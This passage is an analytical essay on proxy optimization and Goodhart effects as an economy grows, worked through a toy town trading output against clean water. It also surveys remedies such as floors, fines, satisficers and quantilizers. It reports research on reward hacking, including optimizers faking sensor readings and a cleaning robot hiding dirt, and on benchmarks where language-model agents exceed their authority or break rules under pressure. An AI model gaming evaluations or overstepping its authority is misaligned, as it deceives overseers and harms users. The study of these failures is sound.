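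This function satisfies compactness at every budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that together guarantee it. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute must stay above some positive number. Each attribute's sensitivity, its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, must never rise as the attribute increases and must approach 0. None of these conditions involves the budget, so they still hold when it grows.

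As the budget grows, the lower bound on water has to be lower for people to end up below the status quo. With a budget of 10, they end up below it if the bound is under 5. That threshold falls to 0 with a budget of 35, about −1.0 with 100, about −3.3 with 1,000, and about −10.2 with a million. So for any fixed lower bound, enough growth leaves people better off than they were, even though the theorem applies on every frontier.

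However, a tenfold increase in the budget lowers the threshold by only about 2.3. For people to break even, the budget must be about 263 if the lower bound is −2, about 5,300 if it is −5, and about 793,000 if it is −10. Each further unit of possible harm multiplies the required budget by nearly 2.7. If growth also makes lower levels of water reachable, even slowly, the lower bound could easily fall faster than the threshold.

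### Neth's objections, and two conditions that growth treats differently

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. The theorem covers only the case where the lower bound is low enough. The actual bound might not be, and then optimizing the proxy can leave people better off. Growth strengthens this objection, since the threshold keeps moving away from any fixed bound.

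Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If no state is worse than some level u, then the set of feasible states worth at least u contains every feasible state. That set extends downward without limit, so it can't be compact. But a proxy can do harm even when utility has a lower bound. Neth's example passes the sum x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps U between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the best state and the optimizer's corner don't move, so the proxy still leads people away from what they want.

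Neth's replacements are the two conditions from the recommender example. Minimal Balance compares the corner with the best feasible state, and Actual Balance compares it with the status quo. Both concern feasible states, so neither depends on imagining a lower bound far below the real one.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed pool of resources, with the proxy representing only some of them. A reasonable settlement would hardly leave the unrepresented parties with nothing. The analogy suits the geometric mean particularly well, because the mathematician John Nash's standard solution to the bargaining problem maximizes the product of the parties' gains. A larger pool gives no reason to leave anyone out, so Minimal Balance should still hold as the pool grows. In the town, it does hold for the geometric and harmonic means, because the best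 state is always an even split. With the arithmetic mean, it fails even at a budget of 10, because the corner is as good as any other way of spending the budget.

Actual Balance is less robust. With the geometric mean, the best state with only 1 unit of water is worth √(g − 1) at budget g. This is below 5 while the budget is under 26, so Actual Balance holds and optimizing the proxy is certain to leave people worse off than before. Actual Balance fails once the budget reaches 26. With the harmonic mean, states with 1 unit of water are worth less than 2 at every budget, so Actual Balance always holds.

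Neth supports Actual Balance with the example of a university department that cares about the significance of its papers but counts only how many it publishes. Neth suggests that reducing significance to the minimum makes things worse no matter how many papers the department produces. This claim is stronger than Actual Balance, which covers only the number of papers the department can produce now. If its utility function is the geometric mean, the department satisfies Actual Balance today but may stop satisfying it after hiring more staff or buying better software. The stronger claim holds only if the department sees quantity and significance as strong complements, as with the harmonic mean. The difference doesn't matter for a fixed budget, but anyone who relies on Actual Balance in a growing economy has to defend the stronger claim, which the evidence on σ doesn't establish in general.

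### A loss that disappears and a loss that grows

Neth's two measures of loss also differ in this example. Actual loss is relative to the status quo, and ideal loss is relative to the best feasible state. A negative loss means people have gained.

| Budget g | Geometric mean: actual loss | Geometric mean: ideal loss | Harmonic mean: actual loss | Harmonic mean: ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
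| 26 | 0 | 8 | 3.08 | 11.08 |
| 100 | −4.95 | 40.05 | 3.02 | 48.02 |

At a budget of 10 the two measures agree, because the status quo is the best the town can do. At 26, people whose utility is the geometric mean are no worse off than when they started, but they are 8 units short of the best state. At 100 they are 40 units short of it but well ahead of the status quo, so anyone who judged the optimizer by comparing life now with life before would call it a success.

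Neth points out that the effort of discovering what people really value, and then pursuing it, is worthwhile if it lowers utility by no more than the ideal loss it would prevent. Suppose the effort would lower the town's utility by 5 units. With the geometric mean, it isn't worthwhile at a budget of 10, where the ideal loss is 2, but it is at 26, where the loss is 8. So growth can strengthen the case for replacing a proxy while removing the most visible reason to complain about it.

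The size of the ideal loss depends on how one measures utility. If utility is M/(1 + M) instead of the geometric mean, M, states keep the same ranking but utility never reaches 1. The ideal loss is then about 0.083 at a budget of 10, 0.095 at 26, 0.072 at 100 and 0.010 at 10,000. It rises slightly, then falls almost to zero because further gains add little utility once people are very well off.

Neth shows that Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Actual Balance therefore fails at a budget of 26 on either scale. Compactness, however, can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks all states identically. The claim that growth turns a loss against the status quo into a gain is therefore safer than any claim about the size of the remaining shortfall.

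Whether a bounded scale is right is a question about values. Forethought contrasts views on which value has an upper limit with those on which it keeps rising in proportion to resources. On a bounded view, a society might achieve most of the possible value with a small fraction of its resources. On a proportional view, it has to put nearly all of them to some very specific use to achieve that much, and an optimizer that uses them for the wrong thing wastes more as the economy grows.

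But the shortfall can remain even on a bounded scale. With the same transformation applied to the harmonic mean, the ideal loss rises from about 0.19 at a budget of 10 to 0.32 at 100. It approaches one third as the budget grows, because the value of the best state approaches 1 while the value at the corner stays below two thirds.

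## Floors: minimum levels imposed on omitted attributes

Growth may never make up for lost water, so the town could forbid the optimizer from cutting water below a set level. Suppose the town has the constraint x + y ≤ g and starts with 5 units of output x and 5 of clean water y. The optimizer could physically cut water to 0, but a rule requires at least 3 units. Unlike a physical lower bound, this floor holds only as long as someone enforces it.

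If someone imposes a floor of 3 units of water, the optimizer leaves exactly 3 units, however large the budget grows. The proof of Theorem 1 still works with the floor in place of the lower bound. The optimizer stops at x = 7 and y = 3 when the budget is 10, and at x = 97 and y = 3 when it is 100.

The floor can still determine whether people recover. Without it, water falls to 0, and so does U at every budget if U is the geometric or harmonic mean. With a floor of 3, the geometric mean returns to its starting value of 5 at a budget of about 11.3, and the harmonic mean at 18. When the attributes are hard to substitute, a small difference in the floor can determine whether the loss is permanent. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.4, the median in the German experiment on trees and income, U approaches 4.76 with a floor of 3 and never reaches 5. With a floor of 3.5, U returns to 5 at a budget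 of about 15.

### What a floor costs

How much a floor reduces output depends on the kind of growth. One measure is the share of output the town gives up. Another is the shadow price, which is the extra output the optimizer could produce per unit of reduction if the town lowered the floor slightly. In each row below, growth raises the highest possible output from 10 to 100, and the floor stays at 3.

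| What growth does | Output with the floor | Share of output lost | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget rises, x + y ≤ 10 becomes x + y ≤ 100 | 7 → 97 | 30% → 3% | 1 → 1 |
| Budget rises, x² + y² ≤ 100 becomes x² + y² ≤ 10,000 | 9.54 → 99.95 | 4.6% → 0.05% | 0.31 → 0.03 |
| Only output gets cheaper, x/A + y ≤ 10 with A rising from 1 to 10 | 7 → 70 | 30% → 30% | 1 → 10 |

If everything becomes easier to produce, meeting the floor takes only a small share of the town's resources. If only output becomes easier to produce, meeting the water floor still takes 30% of those resources, and each protected unit now means giving up 10 units of output instead of 1. Anyone who profits from output then has ten times as much to gain from weakening the same rule.

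### Fines instead of prohibitions

The town could also fine a shortfall instead of forbidding it. Suppose the optimizer's score falls by 4 units of output for every unit of water below 3. Each unit of water the optimizer cuts yields A units of output, and A rises if only output becomes easier to produce. The fine prevents a shortfall only while A is below 4. At A = 3, keeping the water gives a score of 21, and removing it gives 30 − 12 = 18. At A = 5, keeping it gives 35 and removing it gives 50 − 12 = 38, so the optimizer removes all the water. A hard constraint keeps the water at 3 in both cases.

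A fine has to be at least as high as the floor's shadow price to keep the optimizer at the floor, so a fixed fine can also become more effective when growth lowers that price. In the town with squared costs, a fine of 0.2 is too low at a budget of 100, and the optimizer leaves only 1.96 of the required 3 units of water. At budgets of 234 or more, the same fine is enough to keep all 3 units.

This threshold is an instance of a classical result. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once a suitable kind of penalty exceeds some finite level, optimizing the penalized objective solves the constrained problem. But growth can raise that level.

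One can set a high enough penalty without knowing the shadow price, but the margin is large. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training language models with human feedback, gives a lower bound on the penalty weight, equal to the maximum reward divided by the violation one will tolerate. By this bound, with A = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 units of water, the town would need a fine of 1,000 per unit, although any fine above 10 would work. The bound also rises with the maximum reward, and in practice the method uses "a fixed moderate" weight.

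Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticize a slightly different penalty, a weighted sum that counts the protected quantity at every level, not only when it falls short. In the town, this would be a proxy of x + 4y. If A is below 4, the optimizer produces only water, and if A is above 4, it produces none. No weight makes 3 units the only optimum. In their example of a neural network that had to keep half of its parameters, searching over penalty weights took seven training runs, while a constrained method took one.

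Their point about accountability seems to me stronger than their point about tuning. Lowering a floor from 3 to 2 is a visible change of policy, whereas lowering a penalty weight can look like a technical adjustment. In a growing economy, people can weaken the protection without changing the weight, since leaving it at 4 while A rises has the same effect. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model may meet a constraint on its training data but not on new data.

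A fine that adjusts itself is a possible compromise. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, uses a penalty weight that rises whenever the average safety cost exceeds its limit. Whether this works under growth depends on how fast the fine can rise compared with A. Suppose the town's fine rises each month by 0.1 for every missing unit of water, so by 0.3 when there is no water, while A grows by 5% a month. Until A reaches 6, the fine can catch up after each breach. Above 6, A rises by more than 0.3 a month, so the fine falls further behind and the water stays at 0.

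### Floors that rise with the economy

A fixed floor of 3 protects almost a third of the original budget but a negligible part of a much larger one. The town could instead reserve 30% of the budget for water. At a budget of 100, U is then 45.8 with the geometric mean and 42 with the harmonic mean, compared with 17.1 and 5.8 under the fixed floor. The best possible value is 50 in both cases. The drawbacks are that the town gives up 30 units of output instead of 3 and that the reserved share never falls.

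This rule leaves the floor unchanged when only output gets cheaper, because 30% of the town's resources still buys 3 units of water. Tying the floor to output would raise it. If the town requires 3 units of water for every 7 of output, and output becomes ten times cheaper, it ends with about 18.9 units of output and 8.1 of water. With the harmonic mean, U is about 11.4, close to the maximum of 11.5 and twice its value under the fixed floor. With the geometric mean, U is 12.4, below the 14.5 under the fixed floor, because the town spends too much on water. The right way to index a floor therefore depends on how well output can replace water, which people may not know when they write the rule.

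### A robot that leaves everything else alone

In one remedy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. If its proxy is U with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels, the proxy equals U in every state the robot is allowed to reach, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in U.

This guarantee still holds when the budget grows, because the old permitted states remain available and the robot ranks all permitted states, old and new, as people do. In the town, water stays at 5 and output rises to g − 5, so people can't end up worse off than in the status quo. But they may gain little. At a budget of 100, U is 21.8 with the geometric mean and 9.5 with the harmonic mean, out of a possible 50, because the robot keeps water at a level that suited a much poorer town.

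A floor at the starting level would have the same outcome in the town, and it would also let the NeurIPS reviewer's tree keep growing, since it permits increases. Neither rule specifies which attributes the robot should protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

### Changing the proxy as the economy grows

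Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the proxy based on each attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). This is roughly how much U rises when the town spends one more unit of its budget on attribute i. People put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, let the robot optimize for a short time, and recalculate. Each small step raises U because the robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

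The robot must be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps a mentioned one. Otherwise people could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. The robot must also be slow relative to the people who supervise it. Suppose the town has a budget of 100, with 97 units of output and 3 of water, and U is the geometric mean. Water is the more sensitive attribute, so the new proxy counts only water. If the robot can shift 10 units of budget between updates, water rises in steps to 53. The town then keeps switching proxies, so water alternates between 43 and 53 and U stays between 49.5 and 49.9. If the robot can shift all 97 units before anyone reacts, the town ends with no output and U is 0.

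Growth affects which attribute the proxy should include. The table shows the sensitivity of water relative to output when the optimizer holds water at its floor of 3. A value above 1 means that people would gain from moving resources to water.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Budget 10 | Budget 100 | Budget 10, output 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.64 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 2.3 | 32 | 2.3 |
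| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 5.4 | 1,045 | 54 |

When the whole budget grows, the relative sensitivity of water rises in every row. The town has much more output but the same amount of water, so another unit of output adds little compared with another unit of water. The ratio would stay at 1 only if the two were perfect substitutes. The updating rule would therefore bring water back into the proxy, and growth strengthens the case for doing so.

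When only output becomes easier to produce, two effects oppose each other. The town has more output, which makes water relatively more valuable, but a unit of budget also produces more output than before. The effects cancel when σ is 1. The relative sensitivity of water rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. At σ = 1.70, the estimate from the large survey of willingness to pay, the relative sensitivity falls below 1. The best amount of water is then about 1.7 units, so the floor of 3 protects more water than people would choose.

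### Who measures the water?

The main objection to all these remedies is that the town probably left water out of the proxy because it couldn't measure water. A floor is no use if nobody can tell when water falls below it. Updating the proxy requires even more measurement, since, as Neth notes, people must measure U itself to calculate sensitivities.

Enforcing a floor takes less information than this. The town only has to know whether there are at least 3 units of water, not how much output each unit is worth, and a crude test may be enough. Suppose the test uses 2 units of budget and can overstate the water by up to 1 unit. The town can require a reading of 4 and be sure of having 3. Water and testing together then take at most 6 units. If the budget grows from 10 to 100, that maximum falls from 60% of the budget to 6%, which makes monitoring easier to fund.

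The calculation assumes that the optimizer can't influence the error. If it can fake a unit of clean water with 0.1 units of budget, for instance by treating only the water near the sensor, it will meet a floor of 3 using 0.3 units and put the other 9.7 into output. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, but does not prove, that a sufficiently capable agent may degrade the evaluation system itself, so that better measurement no longer helps as expected. The conjecture describes a real weakness of floors. When each unit of resources produces more output, the optimizer gains more by faking, and better technology may also reduce the resources that faking takes.

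Another reply is to restrict actions instead of levels. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, gives each task an explicit list of the changes the user has authorized and counts any other change as a violation. An unwanted email is a violation because it isn't on the list, so nobody has to measure its harm. This seems workable for office software but harder for an economy, where new technology keeps creating actions that no list mentions, and banning all of them would also prevent most growth.

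Neth accepts that changing the proxy, or using several at once, can sometimes avoid trouble, but points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure. Neth's less demanding suggestion is to stop when U falls, but growth can hide the loss. The town could compare U with what growth alone would have produced, though it would then have to separate the effects of growth from those of the optimizer. Neth notes that it is hard to work out why U is changing, and that the effects of optimization may be delayed.

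I think floors fail as a general solution because nobody can set a floor for an attribute they haven't thought of. This objection is much weaker for attributes that people can test but don't know how to weigh against output. Many safety and environmental standards cover such attributes.

### Whether constraints hold in practice

Constrained reinforcement learning applies floors and ceilings when training AI systems. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward while keeping another measured quantity within a limit. The limit usually applies to the quantity's expected value, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, warns that this doesn't guarantee safety on individual runs. For example, a town could meet a floor of 3 units of water per year on average by having 6 units in half of all years and none in the other half.

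Stricter guarantees exist, but only for small problems. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on robotic control tasks with up to 10 state dimensions (the numbers that describe the robot's situation) and says that earlier methods with formal guarantees struggle at this size.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor can't distinguish a clean cell from dirt under a rug. A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two of the four pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then penalized covering dirt and carrying it without delivering it. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, and its final sensor score was 23, the same as the first robot's.

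In this small world, the sensor score equals the true score plus the number of penalized acts, so a hard cap on those acts would guarantee a minimum true score for any given sensor score. Osei proves this but trains with a fixed penalty instead. Other changes may also have contributed to the improvement, because the second robot trained for longer and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The experiment also covers only one layout, and Osei knew both tricks in advance.

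Tests on language-model agents compare systems of different capability. The constraints in these tests are rules or norms that the agent can break, so the tests measure whether it will keep to a floor voluntarily, which is weaker protection than a hard constraint.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. For example, an agent drafting an email might search a manager's mailbox for background. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The three Llama models completed 27% to 63% of the tasks and overstepped in fewer than 18% of runs. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without any violation.

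Some of this pattern is unsurprising, because an agent that can barely use its tools can't misuse them much. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 45% at 4 billion parameters to 61% at 35 billion, but was 43% at 397 billion. Cao and colleagues kept only tasks on which trial runs had already produced violations, so the rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

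In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models with and without pressure to finish a task. In each of their 97 office scenarios, an agent can finish only by breaking a rule. To apply pressure, they told the models to keep going until the task was done, and sent them back to work when they stopped early. Violations rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the same rule directly. Ignorance was rarely the cause, since 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. Many of these models seem to weigh a written rule against finishing the task, and to break it if finishing matters enough.

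More capable agents don't always break more rules. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. Violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. From one model generation to the next, the rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

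Stricter control of the agent can also greatly reduce the useful work it does. When Cao and colleagues made one Qwen model write a plan before executing it, violations fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but the success rate among the compliant runs fell from 94% to 23%. In the town example, this is like saving most of the water by nearly shutting down the factories.

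## Proxies with a target or diminishing returns

Floors and fines restrain an optimizer whose score always rises with output. The town could instead choose a proxy that stops rising once output reaches a target. Suppose the target is 12 units, so that 12 units score the same as 1,200. As before, x + y ≤ g, water can fall to 0, and the town starts with 5 units of each at a budget of 10.

Until the budget passes 12, the target makes no difference. Removing water still allows more output that counts toward the score, so the optimizer leaves none. Above 12, extra output no longer raises the score, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails. At a budget of 20, the optimizer can produce 12 units and leave anything from 0 to 8 units of water with the same score. If U is the geometric mean, these states are worth between 0 and 9.8 to people, and the best feasible state is worth 10. From a budget of 24, the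 top-scoring states include both the even split, which is best for people, and a state with no water.

Growth couldn't make up for a loss when people's own utility satiated. Satiation in the proxy makes it possible for growth to prevent the loss, but doesn't ensure that the optimizer will avoid it.

### What settles a tie

When many states get the same proxy score, something else has to decide among them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* explicitly breaks such ties by listing every possible distribution of outcomes in a fixed order and having the agent take whichever of its best options comes first. The order is arbitrary, so it gives the water no special protection.

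A tie-breaking rule that sounds harmless can be worse than an arbitrary one. If the optimizer breaks ties by spending as little as possible, it chooses 12 units of output and no water, because keeping water uses budget. It leaves 8 units of the budget unspent.

If the optimizer chooses among all the tied states with equal probability, including those with surplus output or unspent budget, the town is more likely to keep at least its original 5 units of water as its budget grows. The chance is 14% at a budget of 20 and 89% at a budget of 100.

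Inertia may matter more than either rule. Suppose the optimizer changes only what it must to reach the target. If the budget has already grown to 20 when it starts, it raises output from 5 to 12 and leaves the water at 5, at a cost of 17. If it starts while the budget is still 10, it converts all the water into output. When the budget later reaches 20, it adds the last 2 units of output and stops without restoring the water, which is not part of its goal. The final budget and the proxy are the same in both cases, but people end up with a U of 7.7 in the first and 0 in the second. With the original proxy, the order of events made no difference because the optimizer removed the water either way.

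Side effects can also determine whether the optimizer pollutes the river. If a polluting process finishes slightly sooner than a clean one, an optimizer with even a faint preference for speed will choose the polluting process. Once the proxy is satisfied, it no longer gives the optimizer a reason to pollute, but it doesn't provide a reason to keep the water clean either.

### Uncertainty brings the corner back

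So far, output has been certain. Suppose instead that actual output is x plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the optimizer maximizes the probability of reaching 12 units. This probability is a proxy that omits water and is continuous and strictly increasing in x, so Theorem 1 applies again at every budget.

At a budget of 20, the optimizer could plan for 15 units of output and keep 5 units of water, with a 99.87% chance of success. It instead plans for 20 units of output and keeps no water, because this cuts the chance of failure from about 1 in 740 to less than 1 in a quadrillion. At a budget of 30, keeping 5 units of water would add less than 10⁻³⁸ to the chance of failure. The optimizer still keeps none, because the benefit of extra output shrinks as the budget grows but never reaches zero.

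This result depends on the error having no limit. If actual output never misses the plan by more than 2 units, a plan for 14 is certain to succeed, and at a budget of 20 the optimizer is again indifferent among water levels from 0 to 6. The result also depends on the optimizer maximizing the probability of success. If a 95% chance is enough, it can plan for about 13.6 units, which leaves up to 6.4 units for water.

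### Satisficers

An agent that stops at "enough" in this way is a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may not be much safer than a maximizer. Armstrong's satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. It doesn't keep making more or recounting the ones it has, as an agent maximizing a bounded utility might.

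A satisficer that can rewrite itself may become a maximizer. An agent that maximizes some quantity will achieve at least as much of it in expectation as one that satisfices, so becoming a maximizer is one way to meet the target. For a self-improving agent, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that people should expect a satisficer to be as dangerous as a maximizer unless its designers have ruled out every variant of this move.

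A reader of Armstrong's post supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of 9 paperclips. A game show tosses a coin and gives her 8 if she loses. If she wins, it offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns the 9 down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she became a maximizer, she would turn down the 9 and take the 10, which would raise her expected prize to 9.

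Growth can remove this motive. If the show gets richer and raises its consolation prize to 9, Sally meets her target without changing. She would also meet it as a maximizer, so she is now indifferent to becoming one. As another reader objected, a satisficer isn't well defined until someone says what it does when several plans are good enough. This seems a better criticism than the claim that satisficers want to become maximizers, because it applies even when the target is easy to reach.

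A third reader suggested a two-sided target, such as more than 8 and fewer than 11 paperclips. An agent with this goal has a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot. Armstrong replied that this is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function.

The reply matters when there is uncertainty. Suppose the town wants between 11 and 13 units of output, and the optimizer maximizes the probability of landing in that range. It has no reason to plan for more than 12, but it will spend budget on better control of the factories if it can. If z units of spending reduce the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1/(1 + z), the probability of success is 68% with no spending and 99.99% with 3 units. Further spending always helps a little, so at a budget of 20 the optimizer puts the remaining 8 units into control and leaves no water, even though the two-sided target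 prevents excess production.

A target for *expected* output avoids this, because an average of exactly 12 leaves nothing to improve. But a wild gamble can also average 12. At a budget of 20, the town could meet the target with a project that has a 60% chance of producing 20 units and otherwise produces nothing. At a budget of 1,200, it could meet the target with a 1% chance of 1,200 units. Growth makes larger gambles possible, so a target for the average also needs some limit on risk.

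### Aspiration-based agents

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent designed around targets of this kind. People give the agent several measurements and an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the measurements' expected totals. In one example, the aspiration is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the measurements into a single score or tries to maximize any of them.

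The agent plans one step at a time. Before each action, it works out which totals it can still reach, and it passes a suitable part of the aspiration on to the next step. With a single measurement, it can choose one action freely, then randomize between that action and a second one to meet the aspiration on average. Suppose the town's agent wants an expected output of 12. It picks a project that it favors for other reasons and that would yield 14, and balances it with one that would yield 8. Choosing the first with probability 2/3 gives an expected output of 12.

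The omitted attributes can benefit from the free choice. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could use it to avoid unnecessary side effects, stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could throw the world into disorder. They also suggest low variance, which would rule out wild gambles. They advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since that would bring back optimization in another form. The agent should instead make good actions more probable and leave some randomness, because a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

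In the town, this freedom depends on the budget. At a budget of 12, meeting the target uses the whole budget, so no criterion can save the water. At 20, an agent that prefers to stay close to the town's old habits can produce 12 units and keep the original 5 units of water. This is the clearest case so far in which saving the water requires both growth and a better design.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfills a feasible aspiration, which is a narrower guarantee than this example suggests. They offer the safety criteria only as heuristics. The method also assumes an accurate model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. If nobody can measure water, a default policy protects it only because people happened to protect it in the past.

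### Quantilizers

One can also limit how hard an agent optimizes without setting a target. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, introduces one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Her motivating case is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

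Selecting the top fraction q of actions multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, however bad the proxy is. With q = 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times as high.

Suppose the base distribution makes every split of the town's whole budget equally likely, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% by output. Water then gets between 0 and 10% of the budget, or 5% on average. That is 0.5 units at a budget of 10 and 5 units at a budget of 100, so growth eventually brings the average back to the original amount. A maximizer would spend nothing on water at any budget.

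*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a softer limit, which responds differently to growth. The agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy score, minus a penalty for departing from the base distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the optimization pressure. Applied to the town's random splits, this gives the Boltzmann optimizer again, with λ in place of k. At λ = 1, average water is about 1 unit whether the budget is 10 or 100, and in general it approaches 1/λ as the budget grows. The agent thus preserves a fixed amount of water rather than a share of the budget, as the quantilizer does, because a larger budget offers larger gains in output against the same penalty. With the same λ, an agent in a richer world is therefore less restrained relative to what it could do.

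Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers as an alternative to utility maximizers, partly because they may be easier to redirect when people discover a mistake in the objective. But the protection depends on the base distribution. If it describes what people did with a budget of 10, the quantilizer can't use the new resources. If it includes actions that new technology has just made possible, nobody yet knows how harmful those actions are.

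Rare harms can also add up. If the base distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 for each decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. If the agent makes more decisions as the economy grows, it would need a larger q or a safer base distribution to keep the total risk the same.

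### Choosing where to stop

Each of these designs requires someone to set a numerical target, fraction or penalty. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that people can't identify in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization pressure.

In the town, the point at which more output stops helping people rises as the budget grows. If U is the geometric mean and all the remaining budget goes to water, that point is half the budget, which is 5 units at a budget of 10, 10 units at 20, and 50 units at 100. A fixed target of 12 units is far too high when the budget is 10 and much too low when it reaches 100.

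However, growth also makes a wrong target less harmful. At a budget of 10, every target other than 5 leaves people worse off than in the status quo. At a budget of 20, any target between about 1.3 and 18.7 leaves them better off. The town doesn't have to find the turning point if it can settle for a modest target and make sure the rest of the budget goes to water.

The larger danger may be that people keep raising the target. Suppose the budget starts at 20 and grows by 2% a year, while the target starts at 12 and rises by 5% a year. After about 18 years the target takes up the whole budget, and the optimizer again has a reason to remove all the water.

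### A small weight instead of none

The town could break ties by giving water a small weight in the proxy, such as 0.001 per unit. If output still stops adding to the score at 12 units, the optimizer chooses 12 units of output and 8 of water at a budget of 20, and all further growth goes to water. The same weight also limits the safety margin. If the score is the probability of reaching 12 units of output plus 0.001 per unit of water, the optimizer stops at about 15.5 units of output and leaves 4.5 of water.

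So a weight far too small can still matter a great deal, provided that output eventually loses its appeal. A hard target is an extreme case of this. More often, each extra unit of output is worth a little less than the one before. Suppose the proxy is

ln(1 + x) + 0.1 ln(1 + y), with x + y = B,

where B is the budget. People value both attributes equally, so true utility is ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y).

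The optimizer spends each unit of budget where it adds most to the proxy. The next unit of output adds 1/(1 + x), and the first unit of water adds about 0.1. The whole budget therefore goes to output until 1 + x reaches 10, so the town has no water until the budget passes 9. Beyond that, the optimizer keeps 1 + y at a tenth of 1 + x, which gives y = (B − 9)/11. The table compares this with a proxy that gives water no weight.

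| Budget B | Water, weight 0.1 | Water, weight 0 | Water, equal weights | Ideal loss, weight 0.1 | Ideal loss, weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0 | 50 | 1.11 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 0 | 500 | 1.11 | 5.52 |

The optimizer behaves the same under both proxies up to a budget of 9, so a test in a poor economy would not distinguish them. In a rich economy, the difference is large. With a weight of 0.1, the loss stops growing at about 1.11, even though the water shortfall keeps increasing. With a weight of zero, the loss grows without limit.

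With the small weight, U also recovers at a smaller budget. If the town starts at a budget of 9 with 4.5 units of each, U returns to its original value at a budget of about 17 with the underweighted proxy and about 29 with the other. Water does not return to 4.5 units until the budget reaches 58.5.

Growth helps here because the proxy has diminishing returns as well as a positive weight on water. If the proxy were x + 0.1y, a unit of output would always add more to it than a unit of water, so the water would stay at 0 at every budget. The same would be true with a weight of 0.99. Rising costs can have the same effect as diminishing returns. With the squared costs of the original town, the proxy x + 0.1y leaves about 1 unit of water at a budget of 100.

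If the proxy gives water a weight w below 1, water first appears at a budget of 1/w − 1, which is 99 for a weight of 0.01 and 999 for a weight of 0.001. If an attribute's weight is small enough, the optimizer will produce none of it for as long as anyone is likely to wait, just as if the proxy had left it out.

### Where small weights come from

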